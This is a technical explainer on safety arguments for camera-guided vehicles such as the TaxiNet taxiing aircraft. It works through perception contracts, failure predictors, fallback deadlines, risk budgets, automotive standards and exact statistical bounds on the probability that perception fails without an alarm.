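# Bounding undetected perception failures in a closed-loop safety argument

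## What an undetected perception failure is

An undetected perception failure happens when a machine that steers by learned perception acts on a badly wrong estimate of its own position or surroundings, and the component that should have caught the error raises no alarm. The risk arises in cars, drones and aircraft that navigate by camera. Because the perception network will sometimes be wrong, designers add a failure predictor, a second component that checks for signs of error during operation and switches the machine to a fallback mode when it finds them. The predictor is sometimes wrong too, so a safety argument needs an upper bound on the probability that perception fails and the predictor raises no alarm in the same run. A run is one complete episode of operation, such as one taxi to the runway.

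### The closed loop

Much of the research uses one example, an aircraft that taxis by camera. Boeing built an experimental system of this kind around a neural network named TaxiNet, and several groups have since analysed versions of it. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), the aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan that rolls down a runway at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. From each image the network estimates the cross-track error p, which is the distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error θ, which is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A simple control law turns the two estimates, marked here with hats, into a steering angle:

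φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

After the aircraft moves, the camera takes its next picture from the new position and the calculation repeats. The camera, network, controller and aircraft form a closed loop because each estimate affects where the camera takes the next picture.

Whether a perception error is tolerable depends on the requirement and on the rest of the loop. The law stops steering when φ is zero, and φ depends on the estimates alone, so if the estimates are off by a constant e_p metres and e_θ degrees towards the same side, the aircraft settles e_p + 0.59 e_θ metres from the centreline on the other side (0.59 is 0.44 divided by 0.74). *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) reports mean absolute errors of 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees for TaxiNet on 11,108 images. Constant errors of that size would hold the aircraft about 5.9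 metres off centre, though real errors vary from image to image, so this figure only indicates the scale. It is within the 8 metres that Păsăreanu and colleagues allow before the aircraft leaves the taxiway, but far above the 1.5 metres that Boeing required in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

### A proof with a condition

Control engineers can prove much about this loop once they have a limit on the perception error. They often choose a set R of safe states and prove that from any state in R, the next state is also in R, so an aircraft that starts in R never leaves it. The next state depends on the network's estimate, so the proof must cover every estimate the network might return.

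Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, state the condition exactly. Write f for the vehicle's dynamics, g for the controller, and h(x, e) for the output of camera and network together when the true state is x and the environment (light, fog, rain) is e. A perception contract M assigns to each state x a set M(x) of acceptable outputs, and it has to meet two conditions:

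- Correctness: for every x in R and every output y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) is in R.
- Conformance: for every x in R and every environment e under consideration, the actual output h(x, e) is in M(x).

In the simplest case, M(x) contains all estimates within a fixed distance of the truth. The contract is then a limit on perception error within which the controller is provably safe, and a perception failure is any output whose error exceeds that limit.

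Engineers can prove correctness because it concerns functions they can write down. Conformance concerns h, which they know only through data, so Miao and colleagues check it empirically. They simulated camera-based cruise control in 45 scenarios where the original system had violated safety, and added a correction that bases control on the riskiest state compatible with the network's output. The correction preserved safety in 33 of the scenarios. They attribute the 12 failures to places where the relation they had learned from data between outputs and states did not fully conform.

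Conformance is hard to prove because no equation specifies which images a real camera will deliver. TaxiNet's input is a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, and the image from any one position on the taxiway changes with the light and weather. Researchers who want a proof have to substitute something for the camera or restrict the claim. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) replaces the perception system with a trained image generator, so its proof applies to the generator. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022), in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, estimate an error bound that is valid with high probability, and only in a "trusted domain" close to the data. In both cases, the step from model to aircraft remains an assumption. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*,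 surveyed 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, and found that assumptions about sensing and perception were frequently underspecified.

The failures are also hard to guess in advance. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) used a flight simulator to search for starting positions from which the taxiing aircraft would leave the runway. From one position, in clear morning light, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline, and the aircraft followed it off the edge. At night the aircraft taxied safely from the same position because the marking was too dark to see. From another position, the aircraft taxied safely in the morning but left the runway at night, because the centreline was not visible in the night image.

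A perception failure marks the point where the safety proof stops applying, but it does not always lead to an accident. The contract is sufficient for safety but may not be necessary, so an aircraft may break it briefly without harm. Chakraborty and colleagues observe that a vision error that makes no difference to a stationary robot could be catastrophic for a fast drone. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) reports that labels based on prediction error may poorly represent failures of the whole system.

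### What the predictor and the fallback do

The truth is unknown during operation, so a failure predictor must use indirect signs that the network's estimate is wrong. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, classify predictors by where those signs come from. Some predictors examine the input image. For example, an autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data. Others compare the values in the perception network's hidden layers with patterns from training. Predictors can also measure uncertainty. In Monte Carlo dropout, the network processes one image many times with random parts switched off, and a wide spread of answers counts as a warning. A further group checks one sensor against another. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022),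 in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, test whether the obstacles that a car's camera module reports match those from its lidar, a laser range sensor.

Whatever its inputs, a predictor usually outputs one score per time step, which rises as the estimate looks less reliable. The predictor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Some predictors don't use a score. For example, Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules from TaxiNet of the form "if these neurons have such values, the estimate is probably wrong", and count a match as an alarm.

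After an alarm, the fallback takes over. In the simplest designs it slows the aircraft, and in the model of Păsăreanu and colleagues it reads the camera again and aborts after a set number of consecutive alarms. Ferreira and colleagues note that the usual fallbacks can themselves be dangerous, since a human driver may not react in time and emergency braking can be unsafe on a motorway. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) makes the fallback part of the control problem. At every step, its controller plans a route to a set of states where the vehicle can stay safe using only measurements that do not come from the suspect network. For example, a delivery drone that loses its vision should land, but not on a busy road, so while its vision still works it must always stay within reach of a safe landing site.

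The detection deadline is the latest moment at which an alarm still lets the fallback keep the system safe. A predictor that has raised no alarm by then counts as silent, even if it raises one later. In one of Sinha and colleagues' simulations, the network had been trained on clear morning images. Its estimates degraded as soon as rain began, 20 seconds into the taxi, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 trajectories. An alarm raised after the aircraft left the runway would have been too late. Their proof is strict about timing because it assumes that the perception error has stayed within its limit at every step before the alarm.

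### Four outcomes, two probabilities

In any run, perception either stays sound throughout or fails at some point, and the predictor either raises an alarm by the deadline or does not. One can fill in the resulting two-by-two table from the data of Păsăreanu and colleagues. They counted how often TaxiNet put the aircraft's heading in the right class (left, straight or right), once for all 11,108 images and once for the 9,125 on which their rules raised no alarm. Subtracting the second set of counts from the first gives the counts for the 1,983 images on which the rules did raise an alarm.

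| | Predictor silent | Predictor alarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Perception sound | Normal operation: 6,935 | False alarm: 840 |
| Perception failed | Undetected failure: 2,190 | Detected failure: 1,143 |

The counts are for single images rather than runs. "Failed" here means a wrong heading class, but the rules were built to flag errors above 1 metre or 5 degrees, so the counts illustrate the arithmetic and are not a fair test of the rules.

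The lower-left cell, an undetected failure, is the dangerous one. A false alarm causes a delay. After a detected failure, the fallback acts, and the vehicle stays safe if the fallback's design is sound. After an undetected failure, the controller keeps steering by an estimate that its proof does not cover, and nothing intervenes.

Two different probabilities describe that cell. The miss rate is the probability that the predictor is silent given that perception has failed: 2,190 out of 3,333 failures, or 66 per cent. The undetected failure probability is the joint probability that perception fails and the predictor is silent: 2,190 out of all 11,108 images, or 20 per cent. The two stand in a fixed relation,

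P(failed and silent) = P(failed) × P(silent | failed),

which here reads 0.300 × 0.657 = 0.197, and which later lets a designer divide a permitted risk between network and predictor. The safety argument needs the joint probability; evaluations of predictors mostly report the conditional one.

The miss rate and the joint probability can differ widely, as splitting the same data by true heading shows. With the aircraft pointing left, the network was wrong on only 91 images, and the rules raised no alarm on 89 of them. The miss rate was 98 per cent, but these undetected failures made up only 0.8 per cent of the total. With the aircraft pointing straight ahead, the miss rate was lower, at 66 per cent, but the network was wrong far more often, and undetected failures made up 13.6 per cent of the total. The heading with the highest miss rate therefore contributed least to the risk. A third figure,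 the failure rate among images that raise no alarm, is easy to confuse with these two. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that accuracy on heading rises from 70 to 76 per cent on such images, so 24 per cent of them are failures. An operator can use this figure to judge how far to trust the absence of an alarm, but it is neither the miss rate nor the joint probability.

The threshold determines which column each image or run falls in. Lowering it adds alarms without removing any, so it can reduce misses but can also increase false alarms. A predictor that always raises an alarm has a miss rate of zero, but the aircraft never taxis. Sinha and colleagues call this monitor "not useful", and Miao and colleagues rule out the equivalent controller, which always brakes and stops, by asking that a correction interfere as little as possible (theirs added 2.8 per cent to completion time on average). A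 miss rate therefore means little without the alarm rate. The rules in the table raised an alarm on 17.9 per cent of images and missed 66 per cent of the failures. Alarms placed at random on the same share of images would have missed about 82 per cent.

### Why the number is hard to get

If we had a table like this for real runs, we could calculate the estimate by division. But the lower row is hard to fill. Suppose perception fails in one run out of 1,000 and the predictor misses one failure in 20. An undetected failure then occurs once in 20,000 runs on average, and a test campaign of 20,000 runs has a better than one-in-three chance of containing none. Antonante and colleagues describe the same problem for self-driving cars, where a statistical case based on crashes per mile would take billions of miles, and engineers would have to repeat it at every software update.

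Failures may go uncounted because placing a run in the lower row requires knowing the vehicle's true state, which is usually unknown outside a simulator or an instrumented test track. Antonante and colleagues note that in practice one can rarely measure whether a perception module is failing. An alarm gives engineers a reason to look at the recording, but a silent failure that did no damage leaves a log much like that of an ordinary run, so engineers are least likely to label the cases that matter most.

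The network and the predictor can still err for the same reason. If the predictor reads the same image as the network, rain on the lens may spoil both the network's estimate and the predictor's score. Measuring the two components' error rates separately will not reveal that their errors are linked.

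## Stating the claim and dividing the risk

Before engineers can bound the probability of an undetected failure, they have to write a claim that a test could refute. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) gives an example for a pedestrian detector in a simulated car. It formalises "detect pedestrians reliably", which specifies nothing measurable, as the requirement that whenever a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away, the detector's confidence exceeds 0.8 within 0.1 seconds.

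For undetected failures, a testable claim has this form:

> Under conditions C, the probability that in one run the perception error exceeds E and no alarm follows within T seconds is at most p, with confidence γ.

E is the limit in the perception contract, and it has to refer to the true state of the world. Yang and Wang simulated 100 drives with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The network failed in 31 of them, and their failure predictor caught 29 of those failures. It missed the other two because its rule applied only to objects that the network had classified as pedestrians, and in those drives the network misclassified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification, not a failure of the predictor. Under the claim above, both drives count as undetected failures, regardless of why the predictor missed them.

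The conditions C matter because the same network failed far less often in good weather. Yang and Wang reported 99 per cent reliability over 100 ordinary drives with clear visibility. If the mix of conditions isn't stated, the failure rate could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 31 per cent.

The unit matters because a miss rate that looks small per frame can mean many misses per journey. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, estimate how often a camera-based detector misses a stopped car ahead. They multiply the miss probability, 0.23, by the chance that a frame brings an encounter with a stopped car, 0.0022, and get 0.00051 misses per frame. At their ten frames per second, this is one missed car about every three and a quarter minutes. They conservatively assume that every such miss ends in a crash.

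The confidence γ allows for luck in a finite test. A method with 95 per cent confidence gives a limit that is too low in at most 5 per cent of test campaigns.

### The deadline

T follows from what the fallback needs. Suppose that a failure sends the vehicle along a wrong path at speed v, and that it will reach a hazard after a distance D. The fallback takes a time t_f from alarm to braking and then slows the vehicle at a rate a, so braking takes up a distance of v²/2a. The vehicle stops in time if

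vT + v·t_f + v²/2a ≤ D,

and the latest permissible alarm comes at

T = D/v − t_f − v/2a.

The taxiing aircraft moves at 5 metres per second and must stay within 8 metres of the centreline. Suppose the controller is proved to keep it within 2 metres as long as perception meets its contract, and a failure then turns it 20 degrees away from the centreline. It has at least 6 metres to spare sideways, or 17.5 metres along its path. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 15 metres to stop. It covers the remaining 2.5 metres in 0.5 seconds, so T is 0.5 seconds.

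If the failure turns the aircraft by 30 degrees, D shrinks to 12 metres and T becomes negative, so no alarm would come in time, however good the predictor. Designers can give the predictor more time by slowing the aircraft's taxi, which raises T to 2 seconds at 3 metres per second. They should calculate T for the worst path that the claim covers.

Road vehicles need the same calculation. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the safety requirements for a stop-sign detector. He calculates from the car's maximum speed and its worst-case braking on a bad road that it must see a sign from 80 metres away. Salvi and colleagues count in frames, and find that the object-tracking software loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses and that five more lead to a crash. At ten frames per second, that leaves 1.4 seconds minus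 the fallback's reaction time.

With these values, the claim for the aircraft might read: "In daytime taxi runs on a dry runway at up to 5 metres per second, the probability is at most 0.002 per run, with 95 per cent confidence, that the estimate is wrong by more than 0.5 metres or 2.5 degrees and no alarm follows within 0.5 seconds." Under the steering law given earlier, constant errors of that size would hold the aircraft about 2 metres off centre, which is where the 2 metres in the deadline came from.

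### From undetected failures to unsafe runs

An undetected failure is only one way for a run to go wrong. Every run falls into exactly one of four cases:

- The run leaves the intended operating conditions. No test covers what happens there, so the argument counts the whole run as unsafe.
- The run stays within the conditions, and the predictor raises an alarm in time. The run is unsafe only if the fallback fails.
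- The run stays within the conditions, perception fails, and the predictor is silent. The argument counts this as unsafe too, although some such runs end well.
- The run stays within the conditions, perception meets its contract throughout, and the predictor is silent. The controller's proof applies, so the run is safe.

The law of total probability adds up the cases. The fourth contributes nothing, which leaves

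P(unsafe) ≤ P(failed and silent) + P(alarm) × P(fallback fails | alarm) + P(outside conditions).

The bound assumes that the fallback keeps control until the run ends. If it returns control to the suspect network before then, the network could fail undetected again. The bound also assumes that the brakes, steering and computer work. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) includes this assumption in its template for a perception safety case, where the claim about perception holds only if all other components operate as designed. If the camera breaks at a known rate, the paper adds that rate to the calculation.

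The last term can easily outweigh the others. Salvi and colleagues restricted their detector to conditions in which it had performed reliably, which excluded 13 per cent of their validation images. They assume that another monitor detects when the car leaves those conditions. Without that monitor, this term alone would use up any reasonable risk budget if the car met the excluded conditions in 13 per cent of its runs.

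### A budget of five unsafe runs in 1,000

Suppose the operator tolerates 5 unsafe runs in 1,000. Real limits are much stricter, but round numbers keep the arithmetic simple. The designers allot 2 of the 5 to undetected failures, 2 to fallback failures and 1 to runs outside the intended conditions.

If perception fails in 20 runs out of 1,000 and the predictor misses one failure in ten, 2 failures go undetected, which is the most the budget allows. The other 18 trigger the fallback. If the fallback fails once in 50 activations, its share of the budget allows 100 activations, so up to 82 can be false alarms.

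The designers might now lower the alarm threshold to catch half of the remaining misses. If this raises false alarms from 82 to 200, the system becomes less safe:

| Per 1,000 runs | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected failures | 2 | 1 |
| Detected failures | 18 | 19 |
| False alarms | 82 | 200 |
| Fallback failures (1 in 50 alarms) | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Runs outside the conditions | 1 | 1 |
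| Limit on unsafe runs | 5.0 | 6.4 |

Each extra failure caught prevents an average of 0.98 unsafe runs, because the fallback still fails once in 50 activations, and each false alarm adds an average of 0.02. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces unsafe runs only if it adds fewer than 49 false alarms per extra failure caught. This limit depends only on the fallback's failure rate. If the fallback failed once in 1,000 activations, the limit would be 999.

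False alarms are a familiar danger in road vehicles. ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking, uses automatic emergency braking as an example. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the hazard in that example is unintended braking after a false detection, and the benchmark is the rate of rear-end collisions. Yang and Wang's predictor raised no false alarm in 100 ordinary drives, which supports an upper limit of 3.6 per cent, or 36 false alarms per 1,000 runs. That is within the 82 allowed here, but a limit from good weather is weak evidence about false alarms in rain.

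In an emergency, a false alarm can remove the only safe option. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, studied a drone that has lost its position and must choose a landing site from a camera image. A predictor re-examines the candidate sites and rejects those that seem to contain roads or buildings. On a safety scale with a maximum of 1, the predictor gained 0.805 when they scored it on recognising bad sites, but 0.108 when they scored the site where the drone would actually land. They attribute the difference to the rejection of safe sites, because the image may contain no others.

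### Three ways to fill the first term

Engineers can measure the joint probability directly by running the whole system under its operating conditions and counting the runs in which perception failed and the predictor gave no warning. The count includes the effect of any link between the two components' errors, since each run exposes both to the same rain and glare. Supporting a limit of 0.002 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 1,500 runs without an undetected failure, and engineers have to start again if either component changes.

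Alternatively, they can multiply the failure rate by the miss rate. In the budget above, this is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002. The product is exact even if the errors are linked, provided the miss rate is measured on failures of this network under the same conditions. This method lets engineers estimate the two factors from different data. They can measure the failure rate in ordinary runs, then provoke failures in a simulator or on a test track to get enough of them to estimate the miss rate. The provoked failures must then resemble the natural ones. If half of them involve fog and fog is rare in service, the miss rate will be for the wrong mix of failures.

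The third option is to set the failure rate to 1 and use the miss rate alone, which is valid because the joint probability can never exceed the miss rate. This suits designers who don't know how often perception fails or who expect the rate to change. Conformal methods, which set an alarm threshold from past failures, can bound the miss rate. But the predictor now has to catch 998 of every 1,000 failures to meet the limit of 0.002, whereas 900 were enough when the designers could show that perception fails in only 2 per cent of runs. The bound on the miss rate also still holds only for a particular mix of failures, because the miss rate rises if a new kind appears that the predictor cannot recognise.

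Leaving statistical margins aside, all three figures can be calculated from Yang and Wang's 100 difficult drives. Two undetected failures in 100 drives give a joint probability of 2 per cent. Multiplying the 31 per cent failure rate by the 6.5 per cent miss rate also gives 2 per cent, and the miss rate alone is 6.5 per cent. All three exceed the limit of 0.2 per cent. If only one drive in 20 were this difficult and the rest had no failures, the joint probability would fall to 0.1 per cent, within the limit, but the miss rate would stay at 6.5 per cent.

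### A worked example with stop signs

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, use the second option in a detailed example. A component decides from a camera image whether there is a stop sign. It fails when it misses a sign, and this threatens safety only if the component does not also mark its output as doubtful. The target is a probability of such a failure of at most 0.002 per image with a stop sign, at a confidence of 0.9999.

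The argument begins with testing alone. On 100,000 images of stop signs, the network must miss fewer than 149. A target miss rate of 0.002 corresponds to 200 misses, but the limit is lower so that passing the test gives high confidence that the network meets the target.

Next they allow for use outside the intended scope, which is public streets in Germany. A car may cross into France, or the authorities may redesign the sign. From fleet data and expert judgement, they put the probability o of such use at 0.0005, and they assume that the network always fails there. If q is the upper limit on the failure rate within the scope, the condition becomes

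q(1 − o) + o ≤ 0.002,

so q may be at most 0.0015.

Then they credit a failure predictor. A failure rate of 0.002 gives about 200 failures on the 100,000 images, and they suppose that the predictor detects 85 of these, or 42.5 per cent. At a confidence of 0.9999, the lower limit d on the detection probability is about 0.30. Their condition is now

q(1 − o − d) + o ≤ 0.002,

which raises the tolerable failure rate from 0.0015 to 0.0021. A predictor that misses more than half of the failures thus lets the network fail about 40 per cent more often.

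The algebra needs a small correction. The predictor earns credit only for failures within the scope, so the credit should be q·d·(1 − o), whereas Kläs and colleagues subtract q·d. The correct condition is

q(1 − o)(1 − d) + o ≤ 0.002.

With these numbers, the correction lowers the tolerable failure rate by only about 0.02 per cent. It would matter for a system that often left its scope and relied on a separate detector to detect when it had done so.

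Both q and d are statistical limits, so either could be wrong. If each is wrong with a probability of 0.0001, the probability that at least one is wrong may be as high as 0.0002, and the combined claim has a confidence of only 0.9998. To claim 0.9999 overall, one can calculate each limit at 0.99995 confidence, which lowers d by less than one percentage point.

The 200 failures are assumed in order to work out d, and a network that actually had that many would not pass. Its failure rate would have an upper limit of about 0.0026 at the required confidence, and the sum would be 0.0023. The network can miss at most about 160 signs in 100,000 and still pass with the predictor's help, compared with about 105 without it.

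Kläs and colleagues also consider detectors that flag when the car has left the intended scope. They credit a GPS check, because the frequency with which cars leave Germany and the reliability of GPS in showing it can both be estimated. If half of all out-of-scope use happens abroad and the check catches 99 per cent of that half, the tolerable failure rate rises to 0.0025. They give no credit to learned detectors, which check whether an image resembles the test data. Measuring such a detector's miss rate would require a representative sample of everything outside the scope, and no such sample exists. Its false alarms can be measured on images from inside the scope, and detectors can be ranked on chosen datasets, but neither gives an absolute detection probability. They still recommend these detectors as a "last line of defense" outside the calculation. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023),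 in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception*, also conclude that rigorous design of such monitors depends on data from outside the operating domain.

Errors in the test labels can lower the tolerable rate by more than the predictor raises it. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong and each wrong label hides a failure, the tolerable rate with the predictor drops from 0.0021 to 0.0011. In the test without the predictor, the number of misses must then be below 64 instead of below 149.

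The example covers only the recognition component. Its sum excludes detected failures, as if the fallback always worked, and also excludes false alarms. An argument about the whole car has to include both.

### Residual hazard

Guerin and colleagues propose a measure for the first term that can also take account of how much harm an error does. They give each prediction a safety score for what follows from it. The residual hazard is the average difference between the score with perfect perception and the score of the monitored system:

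RH = (1/n) Σ [R*(xᵢ) − R(xᵢ)],

where R* is the score with perfect perception, R is the score with the actual network and predictor, and the sum runs over n test inputs. In the simplest scoring, an undetected failure scores 0 and everything else scores 1. Residual hazard is then the share of inputs with an undetected failure, which is the joint probability per input. Dividing it by the network's error rate gives the miss rate.

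In one experiment, Guerin and colleagues darkened or brightened images for an image classifier and compared two predictors. Their residual hazards were 0.140 and 0.251. The network erred on about 32 per cent of the images, so the predictors missed 43 and 77 per cent of its errors. The predictor with the lower hazard raised false alarms on 30 per cent of all images, twice as many as the other.

The choice of score can change how good a predictor looks. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car braking for a pedestrian in 53 runs with faults such as smoke, sun flare or missing pixels. When they scored every frame on which the detector erred, the predictor seemed to catch about three quarters of the hazard with little downside. When they scored accidents, it prevented only half, and the car spent 80 per cent less time driving. A safety case based on the first score would have overstated the benefit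 and left out most of the lost driving time.

Residual hazard, like the miss rate, means little without the alarm rate. Salvi and colleagues used residual hazard to compare five predictors, one of which raised alarms at random. The random predictor had the lowest residual hazard, 0.19, because it caught about half of the failures by chance. Salvi and colleagues prefer their own predictor because it raised very few false alarms, but it missed about 96 per cent of the failures and had a residual hazard of 0.40. The comparison is rough because the failure rates implied by their figures range from 0.40 to 0.47, when they should be the same for all five predictors.

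### Why the hardware formula does not carry over

Engineers who design safety electronics have long used a formula of the same shape as "failure rate times miss rate":

λ_DU = λ_D × (1 − DC).

Here λ_D is the rate of dangerous failures, the diagnostic coverage DC is the share of these failures that built-in tests detect, and λ_DU is the rate of dangerous undetected failures. A chip with one dangerous failure in a million hours and a coverage of 99 per cent has one dangerous undetected failure in 100 million hours.

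The same arithmetic works with a network's failure rate and a predictor's coverage, but hardware engineers have reasons to trust their two inputs that do not apply to perception. Chips wear out at random, at a rate engineers can estimate from field data on many similar chips. A network always gives the same output for the same input and state, so its failure rate depends on which inputs it receives, and these change with the route and the season. Kläs and colleagues point out that safety standards currently apply probability targets only to random faults. They argue for extending these targets to learned components, because such components are likely to contain remaining faults and because there are good methods for estimating how often inputs trigger those faults.

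Diagnostic coverage also depends on a list of known failure modes. A memory test looks for bits that are stuck at 0 or 1, and engineers can inject such faults and count how many the test finds. Nobody has a complete list for perception, as Yang and Wang's statue shows. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) calls predicting a network's failures "different in nature" from monitoring software for errors, because a network can be wrong with high confidence. Fog has no effect on a memory test, but it can impair both the network and the predictor, so coverage measured in clear weather may be too high for the conditions where most failures occur.

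### What the standards for road vehicles require

Three documents apply to AI in cars. ISO 26262 covers faults in hardware and software. ISO 21448 covers functions that perform inadequately even though nothing is broken, such as a camera system that misses a pedestrian. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts both to AI. It includes AI used as a safety mechanism, so it applies to a learned failure predictor as well as to the network the predictor monitors.

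None of the three standards (ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800) supplies the risk budget. ISO/PAS 8800 says it cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk, because uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too fast. It calls instead for an assurance argument specific to each project. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams without the driver watching, and it identifies gaps in all three standards. Under ISO 26262, engineers should fix every error they find, which does not suit a perception system that will always fail occasionally. For highly automated cars, ISO 21448 suggests dividing an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle among its components, but is vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that this division has already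 been made. BMW's framework divides the risk by simulating hazardous scenarios many times with measured uncertainties for each component.

ISO/PAS 8800 does prescribe much of what must accompany the numbers. According to Hawkins, developers must trace each safety requirement for the AI either to a requirement on the vehicle or to a known cause of failure. They must argue that their risk-reduction measures are effective, which for a failure predictor means giving evidence about its miss rate. If the AI meets its requirements only for some inputs, they must report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) adds that the document recommends also deriving requirements from shortcomings found in operation.

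Hawkins's stop-sign example shows how a limit on missed signs can be lost when it is translated into requirements for a detector. He starts with a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and converts it to a probability per sign, using the number of signs the car is likely to meet. He then requires correct detection in 95 per cent of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. But a detector that missed one sign in 20 completely and saw all the others in every frame could meet this requirement. Finally, he replaces the requirements on missed signs, false detections and position with a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and notes that developers must justify this threshold against the original requirements. Two detectors with the same score can miss different numbers of signs, so the score alone cannot supply the first term of the bound.

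## Estimating the joint probability from labelled runs

In an invented example, engineers have the aircraft taxi 10,000 times under the intended operating conditions while instruments beside the runway record its true position. Perception fails in 200 of the runs. The predictor raises no alarm in 10 of those 200, and it raises 310 false alarms in runs where perception worked.

| | Predictor silent | Predictor alarmed | Total |
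|---|---|---|---|
| Perception sound | 9,490 | 310 | 9,800 |
| Perception failed | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The failure rate is 200 in 10,000, or 2 per cent. The miss rate is 10 in 200, or 5 per cent. The joint probability is 10 in 10,000, or 0.001, which is half the 0.002 that the earlier budget allowed.

Published evaluations often give the failure rate among silent runs instead, here 10 in 9,500 or 0.00105. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls this rate the selective risk and calls the joint probability the generalized risk. If the predictor raised alarms in half of all runs and still missed the same 10 failures, the selective risk would roughly double but the joint probability would not change. The paper argues that researchers should compare predictors by the joint probability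 averaged over all alarm thresholds. Doing so changed the rankings substantially on five of six datasets. A safety argument needs the joint probability only at the threshold used in the deployed system.

### An exact upper limit

Ten undetected failures may have been a lucky count. If the true probability were 0.0017, the engineers would expect 17 in 10,000 runs, but about one campaign in 20 would still produce 10 or fewer. That makes 0.0017 the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. In general, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for x failures in n runs is the value of p that solves

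Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α, summed over k = 0 to x,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and α is the permitted chance of error, here 0.05. Nobody has to solve the equation by hand. As *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) explains for the two-sided version, the solution is a quantile of the beta distribution, and most spreadsheets can compute it: BETA.INV(0.95, 11, 9990) returns 0.0017. The second and third arguments are x + 1 and n − x.

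Statisticians call the limit exact because its guarantee doesn't rely on a large sample. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves this guarantee for the matching lower limit when testers record one outcome per mission. For any number of missions, the limit lands on the wrong side of the true probability only if the count falls in a tail whose probability is below α. The true confidence is usually a little higher than stated because counts are whole numbers.

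The normal approximation has no such guarantee. Its upper bound is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, which here gives 0.0015, about a tenth too low. The approximation is much worse when failures are rarer. *MCPA* (2019), a paper on estimating how programs behave from random executions, compared three common intervals. For small probabilities, the nominal 95 per cent normal interval contained the true value only 10 per cent of the time. Clopper–Pearson was the only interval whose coverage never fell below the nominal level.

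The guarantee holds only if the runs are independent draws from the operating conditions and the engineers fix the number of runs in advance. A team that keeps testing until the count looks good will report limits that are too low more than one time in 20.

### Multiplying two limits

The engineers could also bound the failure rate and the miss rate separately and multiply the two limits. As in the stop-sign example, they must then split the permitted 5 per cent chance of error between the limits. With 2.5 per cent each, the limit on the failure rate is 0.0229 (from 200 failures in 10,000) and the limit on the miss rate is 0.0900 (from 10 misses in 200). Their product is 0.0021.

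The direct count therefore gives the tighter bound, 0.0017. In this example, that bound meets the system's budget of 0.002 and the product does not. Splitting the permitted error unevenly lowers the product slightly. The miss rate should get most of the error because it is based on only 10 events and is the less certain of the two rates. With 4 per cent for the miss rate and 1 per cent for the failure rate, the product falls to 0.00201, still just over the budget.

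Engineers need to multiply the two rates when no single set of runs contains both. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that brakes for stationary objects. Public road data might show, with error probability α₁, that there is fewer than one such object per 100 kilometres. Laboratory tests might show, with error probability α₂, that the car fails to detect an object in time in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. Multiplying these bounds supports a claim of fewer than one collision per 100,000 kilometres, with confidence of at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂). If the two datasets are independent, the combined error probability is slightly smaller, at α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂.

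Vaicenavicius and colleagues also show how to divide the permitted error when one kind of data costs more to collect. Suppose the true rates are both 0.0005 and the engineers want an 80 per cent chance of proving that each is below 0.001, with a total error of 10 per cent. Splitting the error evenly requires about 19,400 perception samples and 19,400 kilometres of road. If samples cost more than kilometres, the engineers can allow 8 per cent error on the samples and 2 per cent on the road, which requires about 15,900 samples and 26,500 kilometres.

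The product can give a tighter bound than the direct count if failures are easy to provoke. Suppose the engineers provoke 2,000 failures on a test track and the predictor misses 100. The miss rate is again 5 per cent, but its upper limit drops from 0.0900 to 0.0605, and the product drops to 0.0014, provided the provoked failures resemble the natural ones.

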